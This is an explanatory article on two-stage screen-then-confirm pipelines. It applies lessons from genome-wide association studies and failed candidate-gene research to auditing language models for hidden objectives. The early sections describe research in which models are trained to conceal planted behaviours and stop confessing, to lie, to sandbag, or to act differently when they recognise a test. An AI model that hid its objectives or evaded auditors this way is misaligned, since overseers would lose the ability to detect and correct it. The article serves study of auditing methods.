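# Two-stage screen-then-confirm pipelines for finding hidden objectives in AI models

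## Screening, confirmation and hidden objectives: the basic ideas

A two-stage or screen-then-confirm pipeline finds a few real effects among many candidates. Researchers first run a test that needs few resources, called the screen or scan, on every candidate to select a few. They then run a separate test, called the confirmation, which usually needs more resources, on those few. Human geneticists have used this method for about two decades to search for the DNA differences behind common diseases. AI researchers have more recently adopted it to look for hidden objectives in language models.

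A hidden objective is a goal or disposition that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours. Auditors mostly practise on model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known flaw, so that the auditors' findings can be checked against it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as steering conversations towards emotional attachment or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

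### Why auditors do not simply ask

The obvious first step is to ask the model about its objectives, but training can stop this from working. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed readily at first. They then built an automated pipeline to extract confessions, used another language model to rewrite the confessing answers to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. After this training, the models confessed far less often but kept the behaviours. Because the researchers trained for this result deliberately, it shows that this can happen but is weak evidence about how often it happens without such training.

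A model may also have no accurate account to give. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve model configurations predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Models also gave rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The study tested ordinary tendencies rather than concealed goals, so it bears more on self-knowledge than on deceit.

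The two problems can combine. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, think it "likely possible" to train a model with misaligned goals that it is not aware enough of to report, even if it is honest. A perfect lie detector would not flag such a model, and current detectors are far from perfect. On 13 model organisms trained to lie, the three detectors that use internal activity or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

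Some training methods do make it more effective to ask a model about its hidden objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple factual mistakes, and the habit carried over to hidden objectives, raising the F1 score of interrogation from 0 to 0.98 (F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct). Those objectives came from instructions, though, and objectives instilled by training may be harder to elicit. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. It was tested on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The model admitted 16 of its 52 behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it, but it never stated the objective that tied them together. A version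 of the add-on also raised false alarms, producing claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models with that flaw and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models without it. Such confessions are useful as a screen but still need confirmation.

### The candidates inside a model

Without a trustworthy confession, an auditor has to search the model's behaviour and internals, both of which are very large. One of the AuditBench behaviours appears only when the model treats a task as generating synthetic data, so an auditor who never sets such a task won't see it. Sheshadri and colleagues write that checking a hypothesis is easy by comparison, but "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard". Behavioural tests are also less reliable because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

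As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The individual numbers seldom mean anything to a person. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to split activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each direction is called a latent, or feature, and often matches a recognisable concept. Steering means adding a multiple of one direction to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation means removing a latent's contribution. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, and is the usual way to make a model organism.

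In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched 2.1 million latents for those behind a harmful change that fine-tuning had caused in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and narrowed them to ten.

### Variants, association and linkage

Geneticists face a search of similar size. A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, most commonly by a single letter (a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP). A variant is associated with a disease if one version of it is more common among people with the disease than among people without it. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) takes variants from across the whole genome, typically 500,000 to a million, and tests each one for association with a trait. Most of the real effects are small. Bush and Moore (2012), in *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, put the typical increase at 1.2 to 2 times the population's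 risk.

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium, or linkage for short. It saves them a great deal of work because they can measure one well-chosen variant in place of its neighbours. Bush and Moore report that 500,000 to a million such variants capture more than 80% of common variation in people of European descent. But linkage also means that a single causal variant can make hundreds or thousands of harmless neighbours show an association, according to *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*. A GWAS signal therefore points to a region rather than a specific causal variant. The variant that gave the signal may have no effect, and the causal variant may not have been on the measuring chip.

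### What chance does with many tests

A false positive is a positive result where there is no real effect. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect when there is one. Researchers commonly declare a finding when the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, falls below 0.05. At this threshold, about 5% of tests where there is no real effect give a false positive. That rate is tolerable for a single test, but half a million such tests would produce about 25,000 false positives. This is called the multiple testing problem.

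In the best-known demonstration, in 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of tests. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result in a language model with random weights. The model had learned nothing, but some of its internal components still correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple testing would rule out that result. Other cases are harder to rule out because the effect is large compared with chance and looks unremarkable only when compared with the same analysis of a randomised network.

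The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 500,000 variants, 0.05 becomes 0.0000001. This keeps the chance of even one false finding low but considerably reduces power. A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this to sparse autoencoder latents, after a filter that keeps only those with the highest average activity. A latent tied to a rarely triggered behaviour could easily fail that filter, which is a worry when looking for something hidden.

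Suppose the scan has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and 10 of 10,000 candidates are real. It flags 8 of the real candidates and about 500 of the other 9,990, or roughly 508 in all.

| Stage | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the scan | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| After a second test of the same quality | 6.4 | about 25 | 20% |
| After a second test with a 0.1% false-positive rate instead | 6.4 | about 0.5 | 93% |

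*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives the general formula. The share of positive findings that are true is (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α), where R is the ratio of real to null candidates, 1 − β is the power and α is the false-positive rate. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.80/0.05, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 999, so one positive result raises them to 16 to 999, and a second from an equally strict test raises them to 256 to 999. The stricter second test multiplies the odds by 800 instead of 16, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

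Running the strict test on everything, without the scan, would leave 8 real candidates and about 10 false ones (44% real), but would take 10,000 strict tests instead of 508. The scan is useful because it takes fewer resources than the strict test, and it can let through many false positives because the strict test checks them afterward. However, the strict test can't recover real candidates that the scan misses. The scan dropped two, and the strict test loses another 1.6 on average.

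Even replicated findings can be mostly false if real effects are rare enough. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculated how often a finding is true when at least three of ten studies of the same question are positive, each with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. About 90% of such findings are true if there is one real effect for every ten null ones, but fewer than 1% are true if there is one for every 10,000.

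The table also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If half of the false candidates that passed the scan also pass the second test because both tests have the same flaw, about 250 false candidates remain alongside the 6.4 real ones. Only 2.5% of the remaining candidates are then real, hardly more than after the scan alone. The value of a second test therefore depends on what it has in common with the first, and people use the word "confirm" for second tests that vary considerably in this respect.

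### Three meanings of "confirm"

Confirming a result often means finding it again in new data. Bush and Moore call this replication the gold standard for validating a genetic study. Geneticists repeat the test in a separate group of people, using the same definition of the disease, and look for an effect of similar size in the same direction. They want the new sample to be larger if possible, because an effect selected for its large estimate is probably an overestimate (the winner's curse). The nearest equivalent in work on AI models is a holdout set, which is data kept out of the search and used only to check what the search found. Replication is good at removing flukes but does little about linkage. If a harmless variant tends to be inherited with a causal one, it will also do so in the next cohort from the same population, so its association with the disease will replicate too.

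"Confirm" can also mean getting the same result with a different method, which epidemiologists call triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as integrating results from approaches whose key sources of bias are unrelated. Agreement is most convincing when the biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions. By this standard, two sets of behavioural tests provide weak confirmation if the model can recognise both as tests. Combining a behavioural test with a reading of activations would be better, though one would still need to argue that their errors are unrelated.

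In its most demanding sense, confirmation means showing that changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour. Geneticists do this through functional validation, laboratory experiments that alter a variant or gene. AI researchers can use steering, ablation and retraining. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not produce it, since earlier layers might encode something else that affects both. If researchers overwrite those activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that they found the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds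 of prompt.

A latent's association with an answer can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked latents by their association with an answer and then ablated them. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, the model had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across all single-latent ablations that had some effect, association predicted the direction correctly in only 17–35% of cases. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the activations, predicted it correctly in 91–97%. They need only one extra pass through the model per prompt, so a scan can use little compute without relying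 on association alone.

An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Networks often have redundant pathways. When researchers ablate one, another may compensate, so a latent that contributes to a behaviour can look irrelevant.

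## Candidate genes for depression: findings that did not replicate

Before genome-wide scans became affordable, geneticists worked without a screen. They chose candidate genes, whose known biology suggested a role in a disease, and tested a few variants in each. An auditor who tests a model only for the hidden objectives that seem most likely works in much the same way. This approach needs few tests and saves a lot of work when the guess is good. In depression research, it produced many positive findings over about 25 years, but most were probably false.

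### The serotonin transporter and stress

The most studied candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Widely used antidepressants block this protein, so its gene was an obvious one to study. A stretch of repeated DNA called 5-HTTLPR helps control the gene. It comes in a short and a long version, and the short one makes the gene less active. The variant was also common and easy to measure. Early studies linked it to depression, but attempts to replicate the link gave inconsistent results.

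Caspi and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, proposed that the short version matters only for people under stress. Earlier experiments on mice, monkeys and human brain responses had suggested this. Caspi's team tested it in 847 members of a New Zealand birth cohort, counting stressful events such as money or housing trouble between ages 21 and 26 and assessing depression at 26. The short version had no direct association with depression, but stressful events predicted depressive symptoms more strongly in people with at least one short copy (p = 0.02). Among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with a short copy became depressed, against 17% of those with two long copies.

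Only 29 people with two long copies had four or more stressful events, so the second percentage, 17%, represents about five people. Caspi and colleagues wrote that it was premature to speculate about clinical uses until others had replicated the result. By July 2018, other papers had cited theirs more than 8,000 times.

### What large samples found

Researchers already had reason to doubt such findings. In *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies*, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2002) found more than 600 reported associations between common genetic variants and diseases of all kinds. Of the 166 that had been studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently. But well over half of the other 160 had replicated at least once. At a 5% false-positive rate, a false association would need about 14 further studies to have an even chance of replicating once. So either some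 of the associations were real but weak, or something other than chance was producing extra positives.

In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested whether well-studied candidate genes were associated with depression. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times. For 16 of these, they also identified a single most-studied variant. They preregistered their analysis and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, with eight measures of depression and several of trauma and deprivation. Their significance threshold of 0.003 corrected only for the number of variants, which made it fairly easy for a candidate to pass.

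One variant, in the gene *COMT*, did pass on one of the eight measures. Its effect was so small that detecting it with 80% power would require over 100,000 people. With 16 variants and eight measures, chance alone would produce about 0.4 such results. No interaction between a variant and trauma or deprivation passed. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the measures could detect a known effect, but 5-HTTLPR made no detectable difference to the effect of trauma (p = 0.92).

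Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Simulations by Border and colleagues showed that even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been decided by coin toss, their study would have had nearly 100% power to detect an effect that a study of 1,000 people has a 50% chance of detecting.

Scans of the whole genome did find variants associated with depression. In *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared 688,808 people with depression to 4.4 million without it and found associations in 635 regions of the genome (loci), 293 of them new.

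One of the 18 old candidates, the dopamine receptor gene *DRD2*, showed the strongest association of any gene in that study. It had also been the one partial exception in Border and colleagues' results, where it reached significance in one of the two datasets. These results give the old candidate studies only limited support. The 2025 study found associations for 1,568 of 18,737 genes, so 18 genes drawn at random would include one or two of them on average. The particular *DRD2* variant that most candidate studies had tested also did not pass Border and colleagues' threshold.

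### Why small studies kept finding effects

The prior odds that any one candidate gene affected depression were low. By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. If each had been tested once at the usual 5% threshold and none had any effect, about ten would still have looked significant. Biological plausibility should have improved the odds, but Border and colleagues found that their 18 genes, taken together, were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Biology is still somewhat informative, since the 2025 study found that the genes antidepressants act on were over-represented among its associations. But a tendency across a large set of genes is weak evidence that any one variant matters.

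Low power made significant results much less reliable. The strongest signal in a 2018 genome-wide study of depression had an odds ratio of 1.044, so each copy of the risk version raises the odds of depression by 4.4%. Border and colleagues calculate that detecting it with 80% power, at a significance threshold of 0.05, takes about 34,100 people. They also cite a review of 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments, where the median sample was 345 people. As an illustration, a study of that size would have about 6% power to detect the 2018 signal, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. A positive result would then multiply the odds that the effect is real by only 1.2, compared with 16 at 80% power. About a fifth of the significant results would point in the wrong direction, and all of them would greatly exaggerate the effect (the winner's curse). Interactions usually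 take even larger samples to detect than direct effects.

Researchers could also choose among many outcomes and subgroups. Caspi and colleagues reported interactions for symptoms, diagnoses, suicidality and the reports of friends or relatives, among others, with p-values from below 0.01 to 0.056. These results describe the same people and largely the same episodes of depression, so they are not independent confirmations. Border and colleagues ran 32 interaction tests on each of 16 variants, and for nine variants at least one test gave a p-value below 0.05. A researcher who chose the outcome and type of stress after seeing the results could have published a "significant" interaction for any of those nine.

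Finally, journals and researchers favoured positive results. In the review of 103 studies, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them. Unbiased studies with typical samples of a few hundred people can't produce significant results 96% of the time when the effects are this small. The replication attempts that found no significant effect also had larger samples than those that found one, the opposite of what we would expect if the effects were real.

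Pooling the published studies did not settle the question, because a pooled analysis is affected by any selection in the studies it combines. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* reports that two early meta-analyses found no interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress, a 2014 meta-analysis of 81 studies found a very significant interaction (p = 0.0000009), and a later one with 51,449 participants found a small interaction. A better-designed collaborative project then registered its plan in advance and reanalysed the original data of 38,802 people. Its results did not support Caspi and colleagues' finding.

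Some researchers still defend the broader theory that people differ genetically in their sensitivity to stress. *Genome-wide stress sensitivity moderates the stress-depression relationship* replaced the single variant with a score built from the whole genome and found that genetic makeup does affect how strongly stress predicts depression. This supports the broader theory but is not evidence that 5-HTTLPR plays a role.

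### A stricter threshold

Genome-wide studies now usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the Bonferroni correction for a million tests. Many scans cover more variants than that, but because of linkage, the common variation in people of European descent amounts to only about a million independent tests. African populations have shorter stretches of linkage and therefore more independent tests, which argues for a stricter threshold for them. Some studies correct for their own number of variants instead. *Robust Association Tests for the Replication of Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Joo, Park and colleagues, 2015) had 246,758 variants and so used a threshold of 2.03 × 10⁻⁷, about four times as lenient as the usual one.

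A result that passes the 5 × 10⁻⁸ significance threshold multiplies the odds that an effect is real by 16 million if the study has 80% power, and by 2 million if it has 10% power. A study with low power will miss most real effects at this threshold, but the effects it reports will rarely be due to chance.

Other errors can still get through. If a laboratory misreads a variant more often in patients' samples than in healthy people's, the p-value can be tiny. A threshold meant for one scan is also too lenient for a study that runs several. In *Genome-Wide Association of Body Fat Distribution in African Ancestry Populations*, Liu, Monda and colleagues (2013) ran twelve scans, testing four measures of fat distribution in men, in women and in both together. Three variants passed 5 × 10⁻⁸ in men. In a second sample of men, the same variants had p-values between 0.22 and 0.36.

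### What counts as a replication

In 2007 the US National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) convened a working group to decide what should count as replication. Its paper, *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association*, lists a comparable trait and, for the first attempt, a comparable population among its criteria. Slides from the NHGRI list further criteria: a large enough sample in a sound design, the same variant or one in perfect linkage with it, the same direction of effect, and a comparable genetic model (for instance, whether one copy of the risk version is enough for an effect).

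Each of these removes some of the freedom that candidate-gene researchers had. The working group gives the example of *DTNBP1*, a gene that one team linked to schizophrenia in Irish families. Other teams then reported confirming the link elsewhere in Europe, but the studies had implicated different versions of the gene, so it was unclear whether the later ones confirmed the first. The group also urges journals to publish well-run negative studies, ideally within three to nine months of the first report.

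A replication cohort must also be independent of the first one, which means at a minimum that nobody is in both. This is hard to ensure because large studies pool dozens of cohorts, and researchers often can't see the individual records from each other's studies. Border and colleagues left the British cohorts out of the consortium's data because their participants might also be in UK Biobank, the other main source. In the 2025 study, researchers looked for close relatives across the 49 cohorts for which they had individual data and removed one of each pair. For the rest, they checked for a statistical sign of shared participants and sent suspicious pairs of studies back to their analysts.

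The analysis must also be chosen without looking at the new data. Joo and colleagues fix the genetic model and the direction of the effect from the first stage, then test only for an effect in that direction. Basing these choices on the first stage is safe because, if the variant has no effect, the second p-value is still independent of the first. Choosing the model after seeing the second dataset would again let researchers pick whichever model gave the result they wanted.

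Two cohorts with no people in common can still share a bias. If the patients in a study come from one ancestral group more often than the healthy volunteers do, any variant more common in that group will look associated with the disease. This problem is called population stratification, and a second cohort with the same imbalance will reproduce the false result. Researchers can correct for measured ancestry or avoid the problem by using family-based methods that compare relatives.

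### When a failed replication misleads

A real effect can fail to replicate because the second study is too small. Border and colleagues tested the 16 strongest loci from the consortium's genome-wide study in UK Biobank, using the same threshold as for the candidate genes. Median power was 14%, and they had expected between two and seven loci to pass. Three did, so the 13 failures are only weak evidence against those loci.

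The candidate variants failed to replicate in the same data, but this failure is more informative because Border and colleagues had more than 99.99% power to detect effects as large as the candidate studies had reported, even at the genome-wide threshold. Their result can't rule out a tiny effect of 5-HTTLPR, but the early studies were far too small to detect one, so those studies' positive results would still not be evidence for it.

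A real association can also fail to replicate when the second sample has different ancestry. Liu and colleagues checked 14 loci that earlier work had tied to body fat distribution in people of European descent, and found significant associations at only six in people of African descent. Correlations between nearby variants differ between populations, so a measured variant that tracks the causal one closely in one population may track it poorly in another. The measured variant can then show an association in only one population even if the causal variant has the same effect in both.

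Differences in linkage between populations can help narrow down where the causal variant lies, but they can also be used to excuse any failed replication. If researchers attribute a failure to different linkage and point to a new variant nearby, the working group counts the new association as a replication only if they measure the linkage in both populations and show that it accounts for both results.

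## Two-stage genome-wide studies: dividing a sample between scan and follow-up

Detecting weak effects at a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ takes many participants. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) reports that 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people are enough to find variants that multiply the risk of a disease by 1.7 to 2, but that a factor of 1.2 or 1.3 takes far more. In the 2000s, geneticists read people's variants (genotyping, or typing) with commercial chips that each measured several hundred thousand variants, and every participant needed a chip. Prices were falling fast, but *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* (Li, 2007) noted that typing thousands of people this way was still too expensive for many researchers.

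Almost all of that money went on variants unrelated to the disease. The two-stage design avoids much of this waste. Researchers genotype every marker (a variant chosen for measurement) in part of their sample, pick the markers with the strongest associations, and genotype only those in the remaining people. They have to choose what share of the sample to use in stage one and what share of the markers to carry forward to stage two.

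*Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2011) describes a scan for type 2 diabetes that used this design. The researchers typed 392,935 markers in 1,363 people, kept 57 markers with p-values below 0.0001, and typed those in another 5,511 people. Stage one therefore used 20% of the sample, and about 0.015% of the markers went on to stage two. The study took about 536 million measurements, a fifth of the 2.7 billion needed to type every marker in everyone. About 39 markers would be expected to pass the p-value threshold by chance, so most of the 57 were probably false positives.

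### Using the data from both stages

After stage two, researchers have data from both stages on each marker they carried forward. The standard approach was to treat stage two as a replication and judge each marker on the stage-two data alone. In *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, Skol, Scott and colleagues (2006) found that joint analysis, which pools the evidence from both stages, has more power than this approach.

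Both methods use z-scores. A z-score is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it is near 0 when there is no association and grows as the evidence gets stronger. Joint analysis combines the z-scores from the two stages as

z = √p · z₁ + √(1 − p) · z₂

where p is the share of the sample in stage one (not a p-value). The weights give the larger stage more influence. They also keep the spread of z the same as for a single test, and the result is close to what researchers would get by analysing everyone at once.

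The two methods need different thresholds. In replication-based analysis, the stage-two data are new, so researchers have to correct only for the markers they carried forward. Joint analysis reuses the data used to pick those markers, so researchers have to correct for every marker in the original scan. This much stricter threshold makes joint analysis look like the worse choice.

### A worked example

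Suppose a team scans one million markers in half of its sample in stage one and carries the best 1%, or 10,000 markers, into stage two. One variant has a real effect, and its expected z would be 6 if the team genotyped the whole sample. The observed z varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1.

1. **One-stage study.** The threshold is 0.05 divided by one million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a z of 5.45. The expected z is 0.55 above this, which gives a power of 0.71.
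2. **Passing the scan.** The expected z grows with the square root of the sample size, so in half the sample it is 6 × √0.5 = 4.24. The best 1% of markers are those with a z beyond 2.58 in either direction. The variant passes with a probability of 0.95.
3. **Stage two alone.** The other half of the sample also gives an expected z of 4.24. The threshold is 0.05 divided by 10,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. This corresponds to a z of 4.42 if the team counts only effects in the direction it saw in stage one. The variant reaches it with a probability of 0.43, and 0.95 × 0.43 gives a power of 0.41.
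4. **Joint analysis.** The expected z is √0.5 × 4.24 + √0.5 × 4.24 = 6, as in the one-stage study, and the threshold is again 5.45. The variant must also have passed the scan, which lowers the power slightly, from 0.71 to 0.70.

Joint analysis has a threshold about 1.0 higher than replication-based analysis, which tests the stage-two data alone, but its expected z is about 1.8 higher. Replication-based analysis uses stage one only to decide which markers pass. It therefore treats a marker that barely passed with a z of 2.6 the same as one that reached 5, although the second has much stronger evidence.

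The scan drops the variant about 5% of the time, but joint analysis loses only about half a percentage point of power compared with the one-stage study, because a variant that fails the scan in half the sample would usually have missed the final threshold in the full sample too.

In the one-stage study, the team measures one million markers per person. In the two-stage study, it measures one million in half of the people and 10,000 in the other half, an average of 505,000 per person. Genotyping therefore costs about half as much if every measurement has the same price. But stage two usually costs more per measurement because it needs a custom set of markers. The table shows how the share of markers carried forward affects power and cost, with cost as a percentage of the one-stage study's cost.

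| Markers carried forward | Power, stage two alone | Power, joint analysis | Cost at equal prices | Cost if stage-two measurements cost 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.71 | 55% | 150% |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.70 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 50% | 51% |

Considered alone, stage two has more power with a shorter list, because fewer tests allow a more lenient threshold. But too short a list leaves out too many real effects, and in this example no list length raises the overall power above about 0.55. Thomas and colleagues state more generally that requiring significance at a given level in both halves of a sample has less power than testing the whole sample once at the square of that level.

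### Biases that joint analysis keeps

The example assumes that chance is the only source of error. In *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits*, Barrett and Nsengimana (2011) tried both methods on simulated traits whose causes they could check afterwards. They split 697 people in half, scanned 3,205 genes in one half, and repeated this for 200 simulated versions of each trait. The gene *KDR*, a real cause of one trait, was significant in 75 of the 200 runs with stage two alone and in 146 with joint analysis. For a trait with no genetic cause, each method gave nine false findings in 200 runs, close to the ten that a 5% error rate allows.

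However, joint analysis also found more genes with no effect. *OR2T34* did not influence the trait but was correlated with genes that did, and its count rose from 79 runs to 140. Of the 12 genes that passed the scan most often, ten were false positives of this kind. Extra power makes any association easier to detect, including one that comes from linkage or a flaw in the data.

Joint analysis can also carry a bias from stage one into the final result. If a laboratory misreads a marker more often in patients, the marker gets a high z in stage one, which raises the joint z even if the stage-two data are clean. Stage two alone would give a less biased result if its data came from a different kind of study. Thomas and colleagues describe a project on breast and colorectal cancer that planned to compare patients with unrelated people in stage one, then with their own siblings or cousins in stage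 two, to remove false positives caused by differences in ancestry.

For this reason, Thomas and colleagues insist that a two-stage study with joint analysis is only a more economical way to make discoveries. Its findings still need replication in a separate study. *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis, 2009) recommends a second study similar but not identical to the first, because subtle biases can produce associations about as large as those of common variants.

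### Finding the cheapest design

Statisticians worked out how to divide the sample and markers between the two stages to reach a given power at the lowest cost. Satagopan and Elston (2003), in *Optimal two-stage genotyping in population-based association studies*, found that the best two-stage design typically costs half as much as a one-stage study. The best design depends mainly on the number of markers, the size of the sample and the relative price of genotyping in the two stages, and little on the strength of the effects, which researchers don't know in advance.

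Thomas and colleagues report a 2006 calculation for 500,000 markers, where a stage-two measurement costs about 17.5 times as much as a stage-one measurement. The cheapest design puts 30% of the sample in stage one and carries forward the markers with p-values below 0.0037, which number about 1,850. Stage one accounts for 87% of the total cost, which is 40% of the cost of a one-stage study with similar power. The final threshold is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more lenient than the Bonferroni threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁷, because a false marker must pass both the scan and the joint test.

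With the same number of people as the one-stage study, these figures would cut the cost to about 35%, so the cheapest design must need roughly 15% more people. The calculation counts only the cost of genotyping. If the disease is rare or recruiting patients is expensive, the extra people could use up much of the saving. Thomas and colleagues note that a design with only slightly more people than a one-stage study can still save a lot.

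When the total sample is fixed, making stage one too small greatly reduces power. Pan and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients and 2,000 healthy people with 500,000 markers and carried forward the markers with p-values below 0.0001. In one of their scenarios, joint analysis had a power of 0.85 with half of the sample in stage one, but only 0.47 with 30%. Doubling the p-value cutoff to 0.0002 raised the power of the 30% design to 0.54. A small stage one therefore needs a lenient cutoff, which is why the cheapest design carries forward so many markers.

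Researchers also found ways to make each stage cheaper. Li grouped neighbouring markers that were in strong linkage and carried forward only the best one from each group. In simulated data, this cut the number of stage-two markers from 1,846 to 781 without locating the causal gene less precisely. However, if the laboratory test for one marker fails, researchers lose their information on a whole region. Another method mixes the DNA of many patients, does the same for healthy people, and measures how common each variant is in the two mixtures. This could cut the cost of stage one drastically, but comparable mixtures are hard to prepare and measure.

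Researchers can use known biology to help choose which markers to carry forward. Thomas and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to, for example, markers in or near genes or markers reported in earlier studies. These methods can raise power substantially when the prior information is good, and they do little harm when it is poor. Weighting markers this way is safer than the candidate-gene approach because a marker with no known function can still pass if its association is strong enough.

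The scan also has to use a test that can detect the kind of effect the variant has. The usual test assumes that each copy of the risk version adds about the same amount of risk. Pan and colleagues simulated a variant that matters only in people with two copies. With 5,000 patients and 5,000 healthy people, joint analysis with the usual test had a power of 0.06. A test that takes the strongest result from three genetic models had a power of 0.76, and when the usual assumption was correct, its power was at most seven percentage points lower than the usual test's. Pan and colleagues then applied both tests to two markers from the diabetes scan. One marker, which the original team had not listed among its main findings, was significant with both tests but not with a third, which compares how common each version is. They call for further experiments on this marker.

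### When one stage is better

A two-stage design has more power than testing every marker in everyone only when the budget is fixed, because the savings on genotyping let researchers include more people. If genotyping were free, testing every marker in everyone would have more power. Some researchers hoped that the smaller correction from testing fewer markers in stage two would also raise power, but Kraft and colleagues reject this as the main reason for using a two-stage design.

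Rohlfs, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *One-stage design is empirically more powerful than two-stage design*, tested a two-stage design in which the second stage saved no money. They analysed 82 simulated datasets from a genetics workshop, each with 1,500 two-child families and 9,187 markers. One test compared families with each other, and a second, statistically independent test examined which variants parents had passed on to their children. The two-stage method used the comparison between families to choose ten markers, then judged those ten by the inheritance test alone. The one-stage method added the two test scores for every marker.

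For the marker most closely linked to a causal variant, the two-stage method had a power of 0.66 and the one-stage method 0.85, even though the one-stage method corrected for 9,187 tests rather than ten. In one simulated dataset, a marker next to a causal variant ranked second on the inheritance test but 457th on the comparison between families, so the two-stage method dropped it before the inheritance test. The two-stage method also lost some power because its final test ignored the screening scores, which a joint analysis would have included.

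The two-stage method did have the advantage of resisting bias from differences in ancestry, because it bases its final p-value on inheritance alone. The one-stage method needs a separate correction for this bias. The simulations had no ancestry differences, so they could not show this benefit.

### Cheap chips and large biobanks

As chips became cheaper, the two-stage design lost much of its appeal. By 2009, according to Thomas and colleagues, many researchers were typing everyone on the same standard chip, which was faster, simplified quality control, and let them ask more questions of the same data. One team studying children in Southern California wanted to find variants that affect asthma or lung development, and variants whose effects depend on traffic pollution or tobacco smoke. A custom stage-two set covering all these questions would have needed at least 12,000 markers and cost almost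 as much as the full chip, so the team used one stage.

Biobanks genotyped all of their participants and shared the data with many research teams. Genotyping another marker costs nothing for a team that uses such data, so the original reason for a two-stage design is gone. The team still has to decide whether to hold some participants back for replication.

*Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication* (Huffman, 2018) compares two studies that used UK Biobank to look for genetic variants that affect how heart rate responds to exercise. One team split its data into a discovery set of about 40,000 people and a replication set of about 27,000, and also analysed everyone together. The other used all 58,818 of its participants for discovery and reported no replication.

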